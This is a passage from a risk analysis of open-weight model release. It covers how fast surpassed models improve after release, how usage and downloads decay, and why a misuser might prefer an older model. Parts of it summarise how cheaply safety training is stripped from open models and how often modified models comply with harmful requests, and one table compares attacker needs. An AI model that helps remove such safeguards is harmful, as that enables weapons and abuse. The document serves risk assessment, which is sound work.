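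### The missing figures for biology

None of these waiting times comes from biology, where many developers worry most about open release. AISI warns that its hacking results don't support conclusions about other abilities. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions, but it measured only how often the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct. CAISI's general science benchmarks include some biology, but they don't test whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

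OpenAI's own tests of gpt-oss are the closest thing to a ranking of open models in biology, and they show why Epoch's general index is a poor substitute for one. The index puts gpt-oss-120b below both the May version of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B Thinking, which were released earlier. In OpenAI's biology comparison, the specially trained gpt-oss generally beat both, and on laboratory troubleshooting gpt-oss took a clear lead even without that training.

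OpenAI ran that comparison once, in mid-2025. To learn how long such a lead lasts, someone would have to remove the refusals from each new leading open model, give it the same extra training and biology tests, and record when one outscores the previous leader. AISI already does something similar for hacking, though without the extra training. Until a comparable record exists for biology, a developer can only guess whether a rival will overtake its model there within two months, or even within eight.

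## Can an older model improve fast enough to keep up with newer ones?

An older model keeps its place only if people improve it at least as fast as the best newer open models rise on the same tests. Suppose it starts $L$ points ahead of its best rival. After $t$ months it is still ahead if

$$L + G(t) > R(t) - R(0)$$

where $G(t)$ is what people have added to it and the right-hand side is the rise in the best rival score. For a model that has already fallen behind, $L$ is negative, so the gains have to make up the deficit as well.

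The best open score on Epoch AI's general index rose by 9.4 points in the eleven months to April 2026. An older model would have needed to gain about 10 points a year to stay the same distance behind the best open model, and in practice more, because people also improve the newer models after release. Nobody seems to publish how fast outsiders raise a single model's score on that index, so the evidence comes from experiments on particular tests.

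### Why most improvements carry over

The supersession argument doesn't need an estimate of $G$ if whatever lifts the old model lifts newer ones about as much.

In 2023, Davidson and colleagues tried to measure all post-release gains on one scale. For each technique, they estimated how many times more training computation a model would have needed to reach the same score without it. The estimates were above 5 for most techniques and above 20 for many. Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text was equivalent to about 5 times more training computation on science tests. Training a model to follow instructions was equivalent to more than 3,900 times more on a test of following instructions, but gave no gain on many other language tests. The researchers took the figures from other people's papers and had little confidence in any single one.

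A gain of 5 or 20 may not be enough for an old model to catch up with a much larger new one, because developers could use nearly all of these techniques on any model, and some worked only on large ones. For example, asking a model to reason step by step typically helped bigger models more. A bigger, newer model could therefore gain more than the old one from the same technique. Davidson and colleagues left open how the gains change with a model's size.

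Later experiments mostly support the idea that datasets and tools carry over between models. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) trained three coding models from different families, each with 7 billion parameters, on the same 100,000 examples of filling in missing code. Only the starting model and the format for marking the gap differed. Nearly every score rose for all three models. The exception was StarCoder2, which lost 6 points on part of a test where it was already the strongest of the three.

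*Synergy* (2026) describes software that wraps around a model and stores lessons from earlier tasks. The software raised one open model's score from 63.0% to 82.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, and another's from 60.8% to 83.0%. Some of the improvement may come from lessons about those particular problems, but the two models gained almost equally.

In January 2025, DeepSeek provided a bigger test by fine-tuning several smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, a model it had trained to reason at length before answering. Training one model on another's output is called distillation. The table compares some of these distilled models with the Qwen3 models that Alibaba released about three months later. The scores, from Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), are for AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students.

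| Model | Released | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's own chat version | July 2024 | 6.3 | 2.7 |
| Llama 8B, distilled from R1 | January 2025 | 50.4 | 27.8 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled from R1 | January 2025 | 28.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen 14B, distilled from R1 | January 2025 | 69.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | January 2025 | 72.6 | 49.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | April 2025 | 48.3 | 36.8 |
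| Qwen3-4B | April 2025 | 73.8 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 76.0 | 67.3 |

The existing Llama model improved from 6 to 50 on the 2024 exam, but three months later a Qwen3 model with half as many parameters scored 74. Alibaba had trained it to reason before releasing it, so nobody had to add that ability afterward.

Small gaps in this table aren't meaningful because scores vary between repeated runs. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) lists runs of the 32B distilled model on the 2024 exam with scores ranging from 60 to 80. The model averaged about 57 on the 2025 exam, several points above the score Alibaba reported but still well below Qwen3-4B's.

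### Older bases often gain more from the same training

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) reports the experiment that most challenges the supersession argument. It compared 56 base models, some trained before November 2023 and some after. For the same amount of training computation, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

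Then they fine-tuned all 56 on the same material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage fell to half a point on each test, too little to distinguish from zero, because the older models gained far more. Developers of the newer models had apparently included similar material in the original training, so more of it added little.

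They also ran the experiment in reverse. They fine-tuned only some of the older models, which then scored 9 and 22 points higher than the rest, much like the gaps between old and new models. Training all the models further closed those gaps too.

So a newer model can look much better than an older one at release but have little advantage once somebody trains both for the task. But this result is for models trained with equal computation. Newer leading models are usually trained with more, and that advantage would remain. The older models in the experiment also only caught up with the newer ones and didn't pull ahead.

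An older model can still trail a newer one when both get the same training. *Better Literary Translation* (2026) reports that, after identical training, the older Qwen2.5-7B scored 63.97 on a 100-point quality scale and the newer Qwen3-8B-Base scored 67.25. The newer model is slightly larger, which may explain some of the difference.

### How much of the growth is real?

Published gains for old models can also be misleading. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) examined fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-Math, a popular 2024 base model. According to the papers that introduced them, the 7B fine-tunes beat the original by an average of 27 points on mathematics tests.

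Wang and Heckel suspected that the original was mainly unfamiliar with the tests. They gave every model a short course of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Each model trained first on a single solved problem and then on the test questions, treating its own most common answer as correct. The 27-point gap almost disappeared, and the result held on questions left out of the practice.

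This matters for the margin because if one solved example can bring out an ability, the model already had it at release. A thorough evaluator would have counted that ability in $C_0$, the measured capability at release, not in $G$.

The models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, however, kept an advantage even after all the others had practised, which suggests that learning from a stronger model had added something new. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that the 1.5B version of Qwen2.5-Math scored 11.3 on AIME 2024 and its R1-distilled version 28.7. One team then applied reinforcement learning to the distilled version and reached 34.7, but the margins of error were about 5 points on each side, so this last step may not be an improvement.

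Even if many teams work on an older model, they may mostly repeat one another's progress. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) compares independent reinforcement-learning runs that started from the same base and finds that they tend to improve on the same problems.

The broadest evidence on how far fine-tuning can improve a base model comes from Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They collected scores for thousands of open models and grouped them by the computation used to train the base model. For each amount of computation, they estimated a practical ceiling, the score that only the top 2% of models exceed. They then checked whether later models exceeded it.

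On four of six tests, covering knowledge, science questions and reasoning, the ceiling hardly moved between successive groups of models up to March 2025, but it rose in competition mathematics. The pattern also held for about 2,400 more models, some released as late as March 2026, again with exceptions mainly in mathematics.

Giving an old base model more pretraining compute requires a much more expensive training run. If Zhang and colleagues are right, ordinary fine-tuning moves the model towards a ceiling that stays roughly fixed for many skills, while newer models start with higher ceilings. Their data is observational, though, and they say that a new kind of training could raise the ceiling for all models.

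Zhang and colleagues also warn that an isolated jump in a model's score may come from training on the test, since other people usually reproduce an improvement that works broadly. For example, one fine-tune of Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on a reasoning test where the next-best fine-tune of that base reached 36%. They didn't investigate the cause.

### When an improvement stays with one model

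Some gains depend on the base model. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) applied the same reinforcement-learning recipe to Qwen3-4B and the older Llama 3.2 3B. Llama gained less in mathematics and other subjects with checkable answers. On one mathematics test, it started at 43.6 and finished between 42.6 and 47.8, depending on the version of the training. But its score on a test of open-ended conversation rose from 26.0 to as high as 45.9. The comparison is imperfect because Meta had already trained the Llama model to follow instructions, while the Qwen model was a base model without that training. Even so, a single average for post-release gains would hide much of this variation.

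In this case the newer base benefited more, but another method could happen to suit an older one.

Improvements can also fail to carry over because nobody repeats the work. If the biology start-up in METR's example kept its training data private, other people couldn't run the same training on a newer model. They could generate examples with the start-up's model and distil from those, as DeepSeek did with R1, but somebody would have to do this, and the copy might be worse. Until then, the old model would keep its advantage in that field.

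Most of the evidence for carry-over comes from mathematics and programming, which is a weakness because developers have strong commercial reasons to build new methods for those subjects into their next model. They have no such reason to copy training that makes a model better at designing pathogens, and some would deliberately leave that material out. The newer base model may be able to learn this skill, but an attacker doesn't benefit until someone teaches it.

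Adapters, small files of extra weights that change a model's behaviour, raise a similar problem because each fits only the model it was made for. The coding experiment suggests that moving to a new base model is easy for someone who has the training examples, since the researchers had to change little besides the format. It would be harder for someone who relies on dozens of strangers' adapters whose training data is gone.

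### An old base that returned to the front

DeepSeek's models are the clearest case of an older open base beating newer ones. DeepSeek published V3 in December 2024 and built R1 on the same base the following month. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1 scored 79.8 on AIME 2024, compared with 39.2 for V3. The May update of R1, which still used the December base, regained the lead among open models that V3 had lost to Meta's newer Llama 4 Maverick. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes the update as bringing R1 back close to the best closed models.

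DeepSeek's update scored more than 7 points above V3 on Epoch AI's index, a gain made in five months on the same base model. That is faster than the 10 points a year that a model has more recently needed to hold its position. So an older base can improve fast enough to keep up with newer models, at least for the two months that this lead lasted.

DeepSeek again improved an older model enough to keep up with newer ones, this time over a longer period. DeepSeek-V3.2, which narrowly led the open models in December 2025, was trained from the V3 weights of a year earlier in several further rounds. Its lead was too small to be reliable, but it was clearly competitive with models that other developers had built much more recently.

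R1's performance comes mostly from its new training, since V3 had the same base and scored half as much on AIME. The base also mattered, because when DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, the 1.5B Qwen model scored only 28.9 on AIME. Reinforcement learning and distillation seem to need a large, capable starting model to produce results that compete with the best models.

Few people who download a model could repeat this, since DeepSeek had the staff, the computing power and its own unpublished training data. But some outsiders have substantial resources too. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* says that American start-ups are fine-tuning large open models for their own products, and that the software company Cursor built its Composer model this way from a large Chinese model. A developer who publishes a very large model should therefore expect that well-funded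 companies, as well as hobbyists, may improve it. DeepSeek's base models were also at most a year old, so its results are not evidence that a three-year-old model could rank among the best again.

### Rank and absolute level

Most old models, then, seem unlikely to regain the general lead, though this is less certain for a very large base model in its first year or for a narrow field. But whether a model crosses the danger threshold depends on its absolute capability, which can rise a great deal while its rank falls. For example, if a developer had set a threshold of 40 on AIME 2024, Llama 3.1 8B would have been far below it at release. The distilled version would have been above it six months later, and would have stayed above it after Qwen3 overtook Llama.

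The same happens between generations. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the 70B version of this fully open model beats its predecessor on every benchmark tested but still trails the strongest open models on most of them. A chart of only the leading models would leave out both the new model and its predecessor, so it would not show this improvement.

It is hard to predict which dangerous skills will improve most. OpenAI's malicious training of gpt-oss improved its biology skills more than its hacking skills, perhaps because the model could use a web browser to look up biology it didn't know. The results of Zhang and colleagues might have led one to expect the opposite, because hacking is like mathematics in that a computer can check whether an attack worked, while biology is more like general knowledge, where fine-tuning helps less. Wallace and colleagues warn that if progress continues at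 a similar pace, even small open models could reach OpenAI's "High" level.

Specialised tests can understate how capable a model already is. Wang and Heckel tried their practice method on a benchmark of clinical diagnosis based on real patient records. The model did badly at first because the format was unfamiliar, but after practice it was about as accurate as human doctors. A developer who ran only the first test would have thought the model was much further from matching doctors than it was.

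Newer models can even speed up an older one's growth, because they make better teachers. Llama 3.1 8B made its jump by learning from R1, which came out six months after it. Davidson and colleagues estimated that learning from a stronger model was worth about 10 times the training computation, for roughly 2.5% of the original cost. The student usually remains weaker than its teacher, so distillation from an open model rarely changes which open model is best. But each stronger model gives people another way to improve the old one, even after it has been surpassed.

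## Do surpassed models stay in use?

Improvements to an old model help only people who still use it or would go back to it, and the number of such people depends on the kind of use. People who pay a company to run an open model for them tend to move to a newer one within months. People who fine-tune models often start from ones that are one or two years old, and small models built into other software can stay there even longer.

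The supersession argument doesn't require people to abandon old models. But if many people keep using an old model when a better one of the same size is free to download, it is harder to assume that a misuser would have switched.

### Hosted models

Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies instead of downloading them. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) used monthly records of the ten busiest open models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many such hosts. Meta's share of those models' tokens, the words or pieces of words they read or wrote, fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August.

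Zero here means no Meta model was in the top ten, so some customers may still have been using Llama. On Epoch AI's index, another developer's model overtook Llama 3.1-405B in November 2024, two months before Meta's share peaked. Meta took up to nine months after being overtaken to drop out of the top ten, although it released Llama 4 during that time.

New models can rise even faster. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, and in January it handled 27.2% of the tokens, compared with DeepSeek's 31.1%. In June 2026 both developers still led, but with newer models. @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差 Mozillaレポートが明かす「オープンモデル」の現在地* (2026), a Japanese article about a report by Mozilla, lists DeepSeek V4 Flash and MiMo-V2.5 as OpenRouter's two most-used models that month. MiMo-V2-Flash had dropped out of the top five within six months of its release.

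Customers of hosted models can move this quickly because changing models may take only one line of code. OpenRouter's customers may also be unusually quick to switch. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) considered using OpenRouter's data in *Economies of Open Intelligence* but decided against it, because the service offers a limited range of models to a limited group of users and its figures favour models that have no API elsewhere.

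This is the best evidence from ordinary use for the supersession argument. People who rely on a host can easily switch to a newer model, and most seem to do so. It is weaker evidence about people planning harm, who have a reason to avoid hosts because a host can monitor them and cut them off.

### Old models as starting points

People who make fine-tunes switch base models more slowly. Lambert and Brand counted new derivatives on Hugging Face, excluding any with five or fewer downloads and copies merely reformatted to run on home computers. Llama's share peaked at 44% in August 2024, the month after Meta released Llama 3.1. It was still 11% in February 2026, when Qwen had 69%. Llama and Google's Gemma each accounted for about a tenth of new derivatives from May 2025 to March 2026, even though Meta and Google released few models in that period.

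A tenth of the total is a substantial number of derivatives. People published about 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026, according to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research. If February's ratio of 11 Llama derivatives to every 69 Qwen derivatives held, people published roughly 30 Llama derivatives a day. The estimate is rough because Hugging Face may count reformatted copies that Lambert and Brand exclude.

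These figures group models by developer rather than by age, so some Llama derivatives could come from Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025. Llama 4 comes only in sizes too large for most hobbyists to afford to train, so most of the 11% probably started from Llama models released in 2024 or earlier. Qwen's 69% also includes work on surpassed models. Qwen2.5, released in 2024, remains a common base in research, partly because a shared base makes new results easier to compare with those in earlier papers.

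In the developer's rule, $G$ is the gain people add after release. For a popular base model, $G$ keeps growing for at least a year and a half, so a developer who counts only the first few months of fine-tuning would miss much of the work people do on the model.

But this doesn't show that the old model adds danger once newer ones have overtaken it. Qwen received about six times as many new derivatives as Llama in February 2026, so developers may well apply a useful dataset or training method to a newer base first.

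### What download totals show

Downloads seem to be the strongest evidence that old models stay in use. By 23 May 2026, Lambert and Brand had counted 152.4 million downloads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the most for any model with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Qwen3-8B, which came out nine months later and is far better at mathematics, had 63 million.

However, these totals are cumulative, so the Llama model could still have been first in May 2026 even if everyone had stopped downloading it in 2025. Dividing each total by the model's age gives a fairer comparison. The averages below use Lambert and Brand's totals and the models' release dates.

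| Model | Released | Downloads by 23 May 2026 | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | July 2024 | 152.4 million | 6.9 million |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | September 2024 | 133.8 million | 6.7 million |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 63 million | 4.9 million |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 24.8 million | 1.5 million |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | May 2025 | 8.8 million | 0.7 million |
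| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 11.7 million | 3.1 million |

Among the very large models, DeepSeek-R1 has twice as many total downloads as Kimi K2.5, but Kimi has gained downloads twice as fast on average since its release. Among the small models, Llama leads even after adjusting for age. The original R1 has more downloads than its improved version, both in total and adjusted for age, so people don't simply download the better model. These averages don't show whether people downloaded an old model mostly in its first months or are still downloading it.

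The bigger difficulty is what counts as a download. Lambert and Brand count any request to the part of Hugging Face that serves a model's files. A program that fetches the same model every time it restarts adds to the count each time, and so do bots and automated software tests. Longpre and colleagues found that outdated automatic software was driving a disproportionate number of downloads of models from before 2023. They give the example of vLLM, a popular program for running models. When its developers test a code change, their system automatically downloads OPT-125M, a tiny Meta model from 2022 that few people use.

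Repeated requests can greatly inflate download totals. Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download of a model per user per day, and found 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. Hugging Face's ordinary count for one small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, reached 1.55 billion in seven months of 2026. The site has grown since 2025, but growth alone is unlikely to explain why one model's seven-month count is more than two-thirds of the five-year total for nearly the whole site.

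Download counts can also greatly understate use, because a company can download a model once and run it for years. According to @IT, the payments company Stripe handles 50 million requests a day with open models it runs itself, and none of those requests appear in Hugging Face's figures. Those figures also omit downloads from other sites. eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* reports that Alibaba claims 3 billion Qwen downloads across all platforms, while Hugging Face recorded about 2.045 billion on its own site in the first seven months of 2026.

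The counts probably miss more use of old models than of new ones, because more people already have copies of the old ones. But automated requests inflate the old models' counts, and nobody can tell from the totals which error is larger.

### Downloads as a model ages

Lambert and Brand's figures allow rough estimates of monthly downloads, which are more informative than totals. Llama's total rose from 323.7 million in September 2025 to 476 million in March 2026, or about 25 million downloads a month. Most of its popular models were at least a year old by then. Qwen gained 617 million over the same six months, about four times as many. Llama therefore lost most of the new demand but was still downloaded heavily, whereas on OpenRouter it had dropped out of the top ten.

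Llama's downloads don't seem to have collapsed later in 2026 either. According to eWeek, Hugging Face counted 227 million downloads for Meta in the first seven months of the year, about 32 million a month. That count may include Meta models outside the Llama family, so it doesn't show that Llama's downloads increased.

A few models have enough published data to track their downloads from release. DeepSeek OCR, a 3-billion-parameter model that reads text from images, got 4.3 million downloads in its first 30 days, 5.1 million in the next 30, and 3.4 million in the third month. From then until it was six months old, it averaged 2.9 million a month, more than half its peak.

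Other models fade much faster or hardly at all. Lambert and Brand compare each model's total downloads with the tenth-highest total that models of similar size had reached at the same age. MiniMax M2.1 had 4.2 times this benchmark after a week but only 0.8 times after 90 days. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had about 19 times the benchmark after a week and 20 times after six months. It was never the best open model on Epoch AI's index, so its popularity can't have depended on being at the open frontier.

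Turnover across the whole site can be estimated from data collected by Longpre and colleagues. They took the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks, which gave them 2,875 different models. The weekly lists have 53,000 places in all, so these models spent an average of about 18 weeks on the list. Some stayed much longer, so the typical stay was probably shorter. Most popular models evidently don't stay popular for years, though a model can leave the top 200 and still have thousands of users.

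Their other usage figures can't show what happens after a model's first year. To remove automated downloads of old models, they counted only downloads made within a year of the model's page being created. They argue that a better or more efficient version is usually available well before then. This filter may be sensible for studying which developers are popular, but it assumes that later downloads are mostly not real use, so the figures can't be used to test whether people abandon surpassed models.

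The ranking in Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) uses this filter, so it covers only the first year after each model's release. The paper reports more than 500 million downloads of Llama 3.1 and 3.2 in 2025, "despite being released in 2024", but this figure is not evidence of use beyond the first year. All the Llama 3.1 downloads it counts, for example, should come from before the end of July 2025.

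Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, was the second most downloaded model among those with pages created between August 2024 and August 2025. It passed the date filter because somebody had put it on a new page. It accounted for 2.4% of downloads in that group, after Longpre and colleagues had removed repeated downloads by the same user on the same day. So at least one model stayed in heavy demand for nearly three years after release, and automatic repeat requests are unlikely to explain all of that demand.

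### The 25 most downloaded models

Hugging Face's *The State of Open Models, Summer 2026* (August 2026) contains a much-quoted finding that no model published in 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded that year, and that thirteen of the 25 dated from 2022, as summarised in The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). Taken on its own, this suggests that people hardly ever replace old models.

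But the models at the top of the list are very different from the ones that worry safety researchers. The best-documented entry, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, is an embedding model. It turns text into numbers that software can use to find other texts with a similar meaning. It can't answer questions or write code, and nobody could fine-tune it to give useful advice on making weapons.

Companies also keep using old embedding models because switching would mean converting all their documents again. A search query converted by one model can't be compared with documents converted by another. The old embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had 142 million downloads in January 2026 (Cloudsmith, 2026). It averaged about 220 million a month over the first seven months of the year, so its downloads were apparently still growing.

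Many of the other 24 are probably also too small to raise much concern. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* (2026) reports that, among models with a stated size, those with under a billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads and those with more than 100 billion account for about 1%. A chat model can have under a billion parameters, so we can't tell from size alone how many of the 25 are embedding models, but we can learn little about large models from the ranking.

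The 2022 upload date for BERT and GPT-2, two early language models, is also misleading. In *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) noticed that Hugging Face listed both as uploaded on 2 March 2022 and inferred that they arrived on the site late. But Longpre and colleagues say that Hugging Face was already distributing both in 2019, and their download records start in 2020.

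Hugging Face probably gave this date to every page that already existed when it began recording creation dates. If so, many of the thirteen models "from 2022" are older, and the ranking would be evidence of even longer use. But these models are small components inside other software, so the ranking has little bearing on whether people keep using a surpassed chat model.

### A formula from citation research

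Scientific papers also attract attention and then lose it. Bhandari and colleagues borrowed a formula that other researchers had developed for citations and used it to describe how fine-tunes of a base model accumulate. The number of fine-tunes $t$ months after release is

$$c(t) = m\left(e^{\lambda\,\Phi\left(\frac{\ln t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)}-1\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and $m$ is a scaling constant that they set to 1. The other three parameters describe the base model:

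- Fitness, $\lambda$, measures its appeal relative to other models. It fixes the eventual number of fine-tunes, which is $e^{\lambda}-1$ when $m$ is 1.
- Immediacy, $\mu$, controls how soon interest builds. $\Phi$ reaches one half after $e^{\mu}$ months.
- Longevity, $\sigma$, controls how far the growth spreads out over time. A high value means that people are still adding fine-tunes long after release.

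For example, suppose two bases both have a fitness of 5 and an immediacy of 2, but different longevity. The formula gives these totals:

| Longevity | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 81 | 135 | 147 |
| 2 | 19 | 36 | 70 | 147 |

Both bases end up equally popular, but the first has more than half of its eventual fine-tunes after two years, while the second has less than half after five. If a developer could estimate longevity soon after release, it could predict how long people would keep building on its model. The estimate would come too late to change the decision to publish that model, but records from earlier releases could inform the decision about the next one.

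Bhandari and colleagues say that the formula fits most models well, but in their own results it failed for 10 of the 50 models with the most fine-tunes. All ten came out in the second half of 2024, and they include Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the two most downloaded models of their size by May 2026. Bhandari and colleagues attribute the failures to irregular growth, though the models' short history may also have made them hard to fit.

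For another ten, the estimated fitness was above 30,000, which would mean an impossibly large number of eventual fine-tunes. Some ordinary-looking estimates also give impossible results. With the published values for Google's Gemma 2B, the formula gives nearly 2 million fine-tunes after one year, but Longpre and colleagues found only 1.88 million models of every kind on Hugging Face in August 2025. Either the published values or the stated units must be wrong for that model.

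Bhandari and colleagues also used the formula to predict downloads. From 20 days of data, they forecast that DeepSeek-R1 would reach 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days, but Lambert and Brand counted only 24.8 million after sixteen months. The two counts may treat unusual spikes differently, but that is unlikely to explain a fiftyfold gap.

The formula also has no term for the arrival of a better model. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that downloads level off partly because users move to newer competitors, but the same curve would appear if everyone who wanted the model already had it. To separate these explanations, someone would need to check whether the number of new fine-tunes of a base model falls soon after a better model of the same size comes out.

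Their simpler counts are more useful. Of 4,121 base models, 52 accounted for 80% of all fine-tunes. Most releases never attract much outside work, so a long horizon may matter mainly for a few very popular models. A developer can't be sure in advance whether its model will be one of them, and slow early uptake doesn't rule it out. Some of IBM's models had almost no fine-tunes in their early months but attracted significant interest later.

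### Ordinary users and misusers

Even perfect data on ordinary use would be only indirect evidence about misuse. People planning serious harm are a tiny share of users, so they could all move to a new model or stay with an old one without visibly changing any of these figures. A dangerous fine-tune might have only a dozen downloads, or none if its maker never publishes it.

Misusers also have different reasons from businesses for switching or staying. A company may keep an old model because switching would mean retesting its product. Someone who wants help with a single attack has no product to retest and could switch more easily, but may care less about having the best model. A business may also reject a newer model because of its licence, which a misuser has little reason to care about.

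Popularity among ordinary users can still affect misuse, because it increases the number of versions available to download. Hugging Face counted 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format that lets people run large models on ordinary computers. Qwen itself had published only 54 of them, The AI Wire reports. Volunteers made the rest, and most presumably had harmless purposes. But someone with bad intentions can use the same conversions, and a popular old model may have more of them than a better model released last month.

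## Why would someone planning harm choose an older model?

An attacker has no reason to choose an older model if a newer one is at least as good at everything the attacker needs, but benchmark scores cover only some of those needs. The argument that a surpassed model's later growth still matters has four premises.

1. People keep copies of the old model and go on improving it, whatever its developer does.
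2. Many harmful tasks need only a certain level of help, which a model can give without being the best available.
3. Newer models can be worse than the old one at something attackers need.
4. Making a newer model equally useful takes money, skill or time that some attackers don't have.

Few people dispute the first premise. The fourth limits how much danger the old model adds, because an attacker who could make a newer model just as useful in an afternoon would save only that afternoon by using the old one.

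### What a replacement has to match

Different attackers need different things from a model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The invented example below is for one person with a gaming PC and little technical skill.

| What the attacker needs | Older model | Newer model |
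|---|---|---|
| General ability (benchmark score) | 100 | 115 |
| Ability at the harmful task, where 60 is enough | 65 | 45 |
| Affordable hardware | Runs on the attacker's PC | Needs a rented server |
| Harmful knowledge in the weights | Present | Mostly missing, because the developer filtered the training data |
| Safeguards that come off easily | Others have already removed them | Hard to remove |
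| Ready-made derivatives and tools | Many | Few |
| Predictability | Users know its faults | Few people have tried it for this |
| Availability | Copies on many sites | One official page |

The newer model leads by 15 points on general tests, but this person would choose the older one because it is good enough at the harmful task and ready to use. A well-funded team with machine-learning experts could rent the server and retrain the newer model, so they might choose that one instead.

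The evidence for these advantages is uneven. Hardware probably matters more to misusers than to ordinary users, because hosting companies seldom offer stripped models, which have had their safety training removed. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found only one among the 529 models on OpenRouter in October 2025, so most people who want a stripped model have to run it themselves. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) finds that 41% of the stripped models and related files on Hugging Face have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that suits laptops and consumer graphics cards. But newer models can be small too, and a better model of the same size will probably arrive within a year.

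Attackers currently have little reason to choose an older model to avoid refusals, because people remove refusals from new models too. Sokhansanj cites a team that removed most of the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200, using 2024 technology. In Sokhansanj's tests, 20 modified models complied with an average of 80% of harmful requests, compared with 19% for unmodified models, and some of the smaller modified models did as well as much larger ones. Transformer reports that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with refusals removed have appeared since OpenAI released it.

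Microsoft's Phi models may be an exception. Phi's share of models stripped of safety training fell from 3.5% to 1.4% after March 2025, although Microsoft kept releasing new versions. Sokhansanj suggests that people found Phi's safety training harder to remove. If so, people who strip models avoid the difficult ones, as the persistence argument would predict. Phi may also have become less popular in general.

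Ready-made derivatives matter most to people who couldn't make their own. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend stripped models. Thirty percent rely on one family of derivatives, Dolphin, mainly because a popular program for running models lets people install it with one command. New applications also became more common when stripped models became easier to install, several months before the number of stripped models surged. Developers of these applications seem to care more about convenience than having the newest model.

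There is less evidence on predictability. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* that experienced users on underground forums were teaching newcomers to build cheap substitutes for commercial criminal chatbots. This advice gives people a reason to stay with the models it covers, but forum users could write the same advice for newer ones.

Old models have had longer to spread, though a popular new one can catch up quickly. 10a Labs found that other people had repackaged each stripped model an average of 2.4 times. After it finished collecting data, an account that had published 936 of these copies disappeared from Hugging Face, but further copies of its models remained elsewhere.

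A newer model can replace the old one without matching it at everything, because an attacker can make up for some shortcomings. If the newer model lacks only a version stripped of its safeguards, the attacker can pay someone $200 to make one or wait for a volunteer. If it lacks the knowledge that the task requires, the attacker may need expert help and data that few people have. Having the old model saves an attacker about as much money and effort as it would take to make the newest one equally useful, and that amount varies greatly between attackers.

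### Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion, a family of open image generators, is a clear example of users rejecting a newer model. Its developer, Stability AI, released several 1.x versions between August and October 2022, trained on web images that included pornography. Version 2.0 came out in November. Stability AI advertised several big improvements, but it had filtered explicit images out of the training data.

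In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared the versions on a large site for sharing image models. They counted derivatives users had tagged as explicit and searched for explicit images using three terms.

| Version | First released | Explicit derivatives | Explicit derivatives for each ordinary one | Search results for explicit images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x | August 2022 | 37,075 | 0.49 | At least 179,345 |
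| 2.x | November 2022 | 186 | 0.20 | 128 |
| SDXL | July 2023 | 19,015 | 0.69 | At least 300,000 |

Two of the totals are minimums because the site shows no more than 100,000 results per search.

The filter explains only part of version 2's unpopularity. The ratios imply about 76,000 ordinary derivatives of the 1.x models and about 900 of version 2, so people avoided version 2 for harmless images too. One forum user called it "pretty poor for celebrities, artists, and NSFW content". *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* (2023) reports that Stability AI had also replaced the component that interprets the user's text. The fall in the ratio from 0.49 to 0.20 is better evidence of the filter's effect, because it allows for version 2's general unpopularity.

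People also kept building on the 1.x models. *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* came out six months after version 2 and tested several popular fine-tunes, including one based on version 1.5 and another that blended several 1.x derivatives.

A developer who stopped counting the 1.x models' growth when version 2 came out would have counted three months at most, and would almost certainly have missed most of the 37,075 explicit derivatives. The developer would also have missed much of the growth in misuse. At first, misusers mostly made fake sexual images of celebrities. Kamachee and colleagues attribute the spread of such images of private individuals to tools that people built in the months after release.

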